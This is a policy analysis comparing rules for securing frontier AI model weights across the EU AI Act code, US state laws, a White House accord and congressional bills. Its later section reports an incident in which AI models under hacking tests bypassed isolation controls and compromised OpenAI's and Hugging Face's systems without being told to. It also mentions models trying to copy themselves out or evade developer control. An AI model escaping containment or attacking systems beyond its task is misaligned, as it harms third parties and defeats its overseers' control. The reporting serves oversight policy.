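The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers the theft of weights.

A company that signs the code must first set a *security goal*, which names the attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also take account of how capable the company's models are and will become. The first two groups of attackers are roughly those that define RAND's SL3, and state hackers are included only if the company expects them.

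The company must then put in place protections that meet the goal. The code lists many of them, each attached to an objective:

- a register of every device and place that holds weights, and alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device
- strong encryption of weights in storage and in transit
- access only for people and software that need it, with an audit at least every six months
- limits on how much data can leave through programs that use the weights
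- background checks on staff who could reach the weights
- isolation of the models themselves, in case one tries to copy itself out.

A company can replace any listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. It can also phase the measures in as a model's capabilities grow, and it doesn't have to apply any of them to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. Allowing alternatives addresses the common complaint that checklists force companies to use outdated or unsuitable controls. But it brings back some of the problem in the LabMD case, since experts can disagree about whether an alternative achieves the objective.

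The code also calls for regular independent security reviews and frequent red-teaming, both "as appropriate". Unlike the EU's rules for banks, it sets no minimum length for a red-team exercise and no minimum experience for the testers. An AI company could hire an inexperienced team for a week and argue that this was appropriate.

The NRC also describes the attacker for every nuclear plant, while under the code each company describes its own. One company could plan for criminals and another for foreign intelligence services, and both could comply. That makes sense if one company's models are much more dangerous than the other's, but a company that wants to save money also has a reason to assume weaker attackers.

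Early signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show by other means that their security is adequate.

The act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The fines are for breaking the act, not the code, so a dispute over weight security would depend on whether the company's protection was "adequate". The Commission can use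 the code's list to ask specific questions, such as whether the company has the register of copies.

### What two developers have published

Signatories describe their security to the Commission in detail but publish at most a summary. The material Anthropic and Google DeepMind released in 2025 shows how hard it is for outsiders to compare developers.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted a stricter security standard of its own for its newest model. It said it had more than 100 security controls and described a few, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

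Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in its published safety framework. It recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations don't show what level the company has achieved.

An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind secures its weights better. Anthropic gave examples of what it had done, measured against its own standard, while Google DeepMind gave targets on a shared scale and said much less about the controls behind them. Anthropic's standard seems close to SL3, but RAND's SL3 covers insiders more fully. Neither company published how many people could copy its weights, or enough of a red team's findings for outsiders to judge the result. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret, but publishing a few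 figures, such as the number of people with access, would help an attacker very little.

Basic security questions matter as well as advanced ones. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND rules out this practice at SL2.

### Who can copy the weights

RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights is useful for comparing the two methods because it is a definite number. The limit exists because someone could bribe, threaten or deceive any of those people. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of helping a thief, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would make large defence AI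 contractors report who has access to their weights.

A developer might have 400 servers that can read the weights. An assessor first reads the written policy, which allows up to 20 names on the access list, and then the list itself, which has 18, all approved by the head of security. The assessor then picks 40 servers at random and compares their settings with the list.

Five of the servers still give access to an old project group of 60 engineers. The sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, so the assessor will probably miss them all. A program that checked all 400 servers would find them.

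The developer then fixes the five servers and gives a red team an ordinary employee's login and six weeks. The team finds that engineers who maintain the company's update system can install any program on the weight servers. It breaks into one engineer's account and uses the update system to copy a dummy file the same size as the weights. None of these engineers is on the access list, and every setting on the servers is correct.

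If 12 engineers have this power, 30 people can copy the weights and the developer exceeds the limit. But if only one engineer has it, the total is 19 and the developer still complies, even though the red team achieved its goal. The limit reduces the number of people a thief can target, but it doesn't make theft impossible.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The documents are in order | The developer has a rule and a list of 18 people | Whether the servers follow the list |
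| The sampled servers match the list | Those 40 servers had the right settings that day | The other 360, any unlisted servers, and indirect routes |
| The red team copies the file | At least one route exists outside the list | How many other routes there are, and who can use them |
| The red team fails | This team found no route in six weeks | How many people can copy the weights |

After the red team's discovery, the assessor can add a question about who controls the update system. Neither check would reveal whether one of the 18 approved people had agreed to sell the weights.

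The EU code calls for companies to limit the number of people with such access but sets no number. An assessor could confirm that a limit existed, but not that it was low enough. RAND's figure of 20 is easier to check, although its experts disagreed about this too. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens for the weights to be secure, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

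### Controls that do not exist yet

Critics can object that compliance baselines don't help against the attackers who matter most. On this view, nobody can write a baseline for stopping a top-priority state operation because the necessary controls are still being invented. A list written now would be obsolete or wrong, and would give a developer false confidence that it could stop such an attack.

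RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues identify gaps in current AI chips, whose makers don't try to protect them against physical attack. They leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between sites. The draft also requires developers to screen outside data for hidden attacks, though they acknowledge that no known method works against sophisticated adversaries.

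However, most of the draft consists of measures that already exist. Governments have built secure rooms, isolated networks and vetting systems for decades, and the draft borrows heavily from their standards. Much of SL5 also consists of requirements from SL1 to SL4. A regulator could require all of the known parts now, as long as it didn't claim that they add up to SL5.

Where a control doesn't exist, a rule can still require a substitute. The draft requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area until software and people have examined it, and to invest in research on better detection. Holding the data back is a safeguard that an assessor can check. The duty to invest in research is much weaker, because a developer could spend the money, pass the assessment and be no safer.

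Some of the missing controls also have to be specified early, because chip features take years to develop and a finished data centre is hard to make secure. If nobody specifies these controls until all the research is complete, the chips and buildings won't be ready when developers want them.

Adversarial testing has the same problem. At $60 an hour, 1,000 testers working full-time for two years would cost about $240 million in wages. They would still lack a state's stock of secret software flaws, its spies and its power to threaten people's families. If a smaller red team failed to break in, that would be very weak evidence that a state would fail too.

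The objection is strongest when it is aimed at rules that fix the details too soon. The draft would require developers to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training one model across several distant sites. That rule would impose a huge cost for little benefit if long-distance links turn out to be safe enough. But if the links turn out not to be safe enough, a developer that has already built its data centres around them will face very expensive changes.

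## US state laws and the federal proposals of 2026

American states have avoided fixing detailed security requirements too soon by letting AI developers write their own. A large developer must publish an account of how it protects its model weights, among other things, and then follow it. In late 2026, federal politicians were debating whether the government should write the requirements instead, and who should check compliance.

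### State laws without a list of controls

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) and take in more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that stop insiders and outsiders from copying or altering unreleased model weights, but the law doesn't specify what those practices should be. It must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess its risks, though the company isn't required to use any.

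Companies must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (TechBriefly, 2025).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Regulating AI early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The state therefore trusts companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own practices. In return, they must disclose evidence about the risks. Government bodies can check this evidence, and lawmakers can use it to write better rules later.

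New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 called for "reasonable" cybersecurity protections, the word that caused trouble in the LabMD case. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the bill's text with that of California's SB 53, word for word. The final law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

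Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls it the strongest American framework for AI accountability to date. But Ziosi and colleagues say it and New York's law are similar to California's, so all three laws mostly let developers choose their own security controls. None of the three has an equivalent of the 110 requirements for defence contractors.

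#### What a self-written list is worth

These laws cost developers little, because the main expense is writing documents that many of them had already published voluntarily. The laws also cover the companies whose model weights a thief would most want.

They do much less to make developers' security comparable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has about two pages on security risks out of roughly 20, according to its contents page. Another developer could write ten pages on the subject under different headings, and a reader still couldn't tell which developer was harder to steal from. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in a paper on auditing AI companies, conclude that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

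A self-written list is enforceable only as far as it is specific. SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its own framework. Suppose one developer's framework limits access to the weights to 20 people, and another's promises "appropriate" limits. If an investigator finds that 30 people at each company can copy the weights, the first company is in trouble and the second probably isn't. Company lawyers will therefore advise vague wording. The Pentagon avoided this problem by writing the 110 items itself, so MORSECORP could misreport its score but couldn't reword the items.

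The penalties are small, too. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. The EU can fine AI developers 3% of revenue.

SB 53 also has a significant gap, because theft of model weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the company would not have to report it until someone was killed or injured, unless the theft also fell under one of the law's other headings.

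### The White House accord

*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up voluntary assessments of advanced models by federal agencies and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The White House finished the framework for these tests in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The unpublished framework may still help the agencies that use it, but customers and state regulators can't use it to compare companies.

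In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House containing four commitments and no dates. The dates followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

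- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The accord is structured like a hybrid regime, with a baseline, an outside check and someone senior to read the results. But it is voluntary, and each company writes its own "minimum standards", so the six companies' auditors could each be checking against a different list. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline.

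As a result, buyers can't compare one company's pass with another's, and the government can't order a company to do anything the accord asks. Lists normally handle both tasks well, but the accord is weakest on them. If a company falsely claimed in public to meet standards, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the claim as deceptive, but a company can avoid that risk by promising very little publicly. Microsoft and Amazon are also not among the six companies in the accord, and a developer that trains its first frontier model next year can decline to join.

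The accord's advantage is speed. Companies agreed in early December to hire auditors within the month, whereas any bill in Congress would take much longer to have an effect. The arrangement could become a real baseline if the auditors publish their findings or all six companies settle on similar standards, but the accord doesn't require either.

### Protecting the company and testing the model

Much of the debate over these proposals mixes up *company security* and *model safety*. Company security means keeping intruders and dishonest employees away from the weights and the systems that hold them. Model safety means preventing the model from helping someone build a weapon or attack computers, and from evading its developer's control. The accord's commitments are mainly about model safety.

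A developer can make its model behave safely but protect the weights badly, or the reverse. It might train a model that refuses every dangerous request, then leave the weights on a server that 200 people can access. A thief who copied them could retrain the model to stop refusing, so the tests of its behaviour would no longer mean much. Another developer might guard its weights well but sell access to a model that tells the public how to make nerve gas.

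*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' internal security, describes three security failures at Anthropic in spring 2026. Unauthorised users reached the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, through access Anthropic had given to a contractor. A misconfigured publishing system had already revealed information about the model, and the company had also accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code program. As described, none of these incidents involved stolen weights. All three look like ordinary lapses in controlling suppliers, settings and releases, which compliance baselines normally cover.

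In other cases the model itself carries out the attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident that began while the company was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to attack it.

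A test of the model's behaviour might have predicted the incident, and better isolation might have contained it, so it involves both problems. *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) responds to the recent breaches by noting that such companies can already follow long-standing good practice in cybersecurity. OpenAI itself wants governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, and it lists weak access controls among the problems that have persisted for decades.

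These incidents support having a baseline for company security, though they don't prove that a baseline would have prevented them. OpenAI had isolation controls, and the models got past them. An assessor who checked only that the controls existed would have passed the company, but a staged attack from inside the isolated system might have exposed the way out. RAND recommends this kind of test at its higher security levels.

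### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Two Democrats and a Republican published their discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill that she and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, introduced in July. Mills lists the American AI Security Act of 18 September, which would also impose mandatory requirements, but Hashim and colleagues do not include it among their three bills.

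Others have published plans that are not yet bills. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out her principles in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) appeared in November without an author's name. Anthropic had also been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which leaked in October.

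| Proposal | Who sets the baseline | Who tests | What failure can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | A block on the model, and civil penalties |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent verification organisations | No approval, so no release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mostly the developer; there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | A block on the model |
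| Cantwell's framework | NIST, with other agencies | Independent auditors before release, then continuous testing | No release until the model passes |
| November framework | NIST, the national laboratories, and security and health agencies | Federal examiners inside the company | Liability for hiding serious risks, at least in defence work |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, in the act itself | Evaluators that certify themselves | A court order, if the government can win one |

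#### A goal or a list

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the government should write the standards. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a goal instead of standards. Under it, the developer writes a framework, and a licensed organisation judges whether following that framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk.

King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, defends this approach by arguing that detailed technical standards in a statute can't change as fast as the technology. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, adds that verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that did poor work.

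Both make a fair point about model safety, where researchers are still inventing the tests, but it applies less well to company security. Multi-factor login, quick patching and short access lists won't be obsolete in two years, and NIST can update a list of such measures without waiting for Congress, as it would under Cantwell's plan.

A goal such as "adequate" also brings back the problem of the LabMD case, in which two experts disagreed. The licensed verifier's opinion helps by giving a court a starting point, but the developer will have picked that verifier, and another might have reached the opposite view of the same framework. Requiring a short list of controls in each framework would leave less room for disagreement while allowing the rest to change. The bill could still leave everything experimental to the verifiers.

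The November framework goes furthest in the other direction. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and several other agencies would sort models into hazard levels, publish the levels within six months, and set safeguards for each. The government already does this kind of sorting for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The examiners would check that each model's safeguards match its risk and protect it "from theft and misuse", so this plan clearly covers company security.

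Common levels would make developers much easier to compare, since two companies with equally hazardous models would face the same questions. But the agencies would have to work very fast, and NIST still had no complete draft of its controls for AI systems more than a year after proposing them. The levels also depend on measuring how dangerous a model is, and evaluators can disagree about that as much as penetration testers disagree about how secure a network is.

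#### Stopping a release does not stop a thief

The strongest penalty in most of these plans is blocking the model from public use. That suits model safety, because a model does less harm if the public can't use it. But it does little for company security, because the weights become worth stealing during training, long before anyone applies to release the model, and a blocked model is just as useful to a thief as an approved one.

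Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It partly avoids this problem by having evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. It also provides for civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A penalty can apply on any day a required safeguard is missing, whether or not a release is planned.

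The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, a company in Hugging Face's position could presumably sue without showing which safeguard was missing. Liability gives developers a reason to go beyond the listed safeguards, but it is a weaker incentive to prevent theft. If a stolen model ends up in a foreign weapons programme, its developer may never face a plaintiff who can prove it.

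#### Who falls outside

In July, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted to spare small companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said that tying the rules to large research spending would let smaller firms build technology instead of dealing with red tape. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July version defined any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier developer and placed further duties on those that had spent more on AI development over the past 36 months. The threshold for the "large" tier included $1 billion of such spending.

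A spending threshold is a sensible way to control cost. Cost drove small manufacturers away from defence certification, but no company that trains frontier models is small in that sense. However, spending is a rough guide to what needs protecting. A company could obtain very capable weights cheaply by licensing them or by improving someone else's model, and a data-centre firm that stores another company's weights may train nothing. OpenAI proposes that security duties should also apply to companies that host and run models, which would cover some of these companies.

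### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft attracted more criticism than any of the bills. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent danger of a listed kind that they found.

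The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Poor security for a model's weights would probably not meet that test unless such harm were already imminent.

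In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) raises several objections to the bill. Evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer and its users, but would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and states could no longer regulate frontier AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

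The objection about evaluators is the most relevant to the dispute over baselines. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Scanning companies in the payment card industry already do this to some extent, though they need the card industry's approval. Suppose one evaluator in five would overlook or excuse a serious gap. A developer that learned how five evaluators worked before hiring one would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one lenient evaluator. The ban on payment by result wouldn't change this, because an evaluator that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be agreeable.

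Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on company security are good, and better than those in the July FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also had reason to want a court involved. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls on the company's most advanced models after researchers found that users could bypass their safeguards. Hashim calls the executive branch "capricious", and requiring officials to justify their orders to a judge protects companies from arbitrary ones, though it can be too slow when the danger is real. The SAFE AI Act draft instead gives the commerce secretary emergency powers, and its sponsors promise due process alongside them.

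An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reported the planned revision.

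### Evaluators inside the companies

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wants a law requiring them at every company. The SAFE AI Act and the November framework would use government staff as examiners. The November framework is modeled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. Its examiners would have full access to a developer's facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the developer builds each model. Using government staff means that developers would not choose and pay their own examiners, but the government would have to compete with those developers to hire qualified people.

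An evaluator who stays for months can learn things that neither a visiting assessor nor a red team would, such as whether engineers follow the access policy when a deadline is near. Evaluators at different developers could also ask the same questions, such as how many people can copy the weights. Customers and investors could compare the answers only if the law let the evaluators publish them. European rules don't allow that for the results of staged attacks on banks.

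Testing how a model behaves takes different skills from finding a forgotten server or an access list with too many people on it, so the teams would need network specialists as well. They would also have to omit some details of company security from anything they published, because a precise account of a weakness helps attackers.

The cost would be modest for companies of this size. At a penetration tester's average of $60 an hour, six full-time evaluators would cost about $720,000 a year, or $2.2 million over three years. That is about 0.2% of the $1 billion in AI spending that would have put a company in the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier in July. Even if AI specialists cost five times as much, the total would be around 1%. There may be too few qualified people, but a handful of developers need far fewer than the 100,000 or so defence companies that were supposed to find certified assessors.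 Lawmakers still have to decide what the job involves, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as still learning about it and its pitfalls.

Embedded evaluators also work better with a baseline. Without one, each team decides what to look at and how much a weakness matters, and these judgements can vary widely, as they did among the ten testers at the American university. Evaluators at every company could share a common list and would answer the same 50 or 100 questions first, then spend the rest of their time on whatever worried them.

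### Those who want no federal mandate

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Trump administration has concentrated on winning a race with China and removing regulations it thinks slow American companies. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI. The administration's conduct is less consistent. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

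Opponents of a mandate argue that rules written now may be wrong within a year, that they may slow American companies but not Chinese ones, and that an agency with the power to block a model may use it to punish a company it dislikes. These are substantial objections to licensing models, but they are much weaker against a baseline for company security, because if a foreign government steals a company's weights, the company loses whatever lead it had. People who want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones should therefore care about theft at least as much as advocates of regulation do.

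Developers already have some reason to protect such valuable property, but they will tend to spend less on protection than the public would want, because they bear only part of the loss when a dangerous model gets out. The strictest controls also slow down researchers, so a company that adopts them alone falls behind its rivals. A common rule removes that disadvantage, at least among American companies.

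Developers face state rules even without a federal law. Opponents spent a year trying to stop Congress from acting, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, and Illinois passed its own law in the meantime. Companies that dislike mandates may find it cheaper to comply with one federal list of requirements than with a growing number of state lists. Under the new bills, they would have to comply with both, because states could still add requirements.

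### Those who think the plans too weak

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than any federal law. They argued that technology companies have repeatedly shown they can't be trusted to write their own safety rules. By that measure, SB 53, the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act all fall short. ARI had also complained in July that the original FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious omission for enforcement, since a whistleblower started the case against MORSECORP.

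Some developers now want more government involvement too. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own tests and outside assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should demand verifiable evidence for what AI systems produce where it can, instead of accepting it on faith in institutions.

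Even the strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act, may take effect late. It would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, those measures would apply from September 2028. The delay is reasonable for tests the government doesn't yet know how to run and for evaluators it hasn't yet hired.

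An 18-month wait is harder to justify for basic company security. A developer doesn't need that long to keep weights off laptops, patch its servers within three weeks or count the people who can copy a model. RAND listed the first two in 2024 as part of its second-lowest security level. Congress could require a short list of such controls within 90 days and add staged attacks once it had qualified people to run them, much as European supervisors reserve their most demanding tests for banks that already have the basics in place. A developer that fails such a short list is open to attackers far weaker than spies, although critics of checklists would be right that passing it proves very little about whether a spy could get in. Under the state laws and the accord, people outside the company might never learn of a failure.
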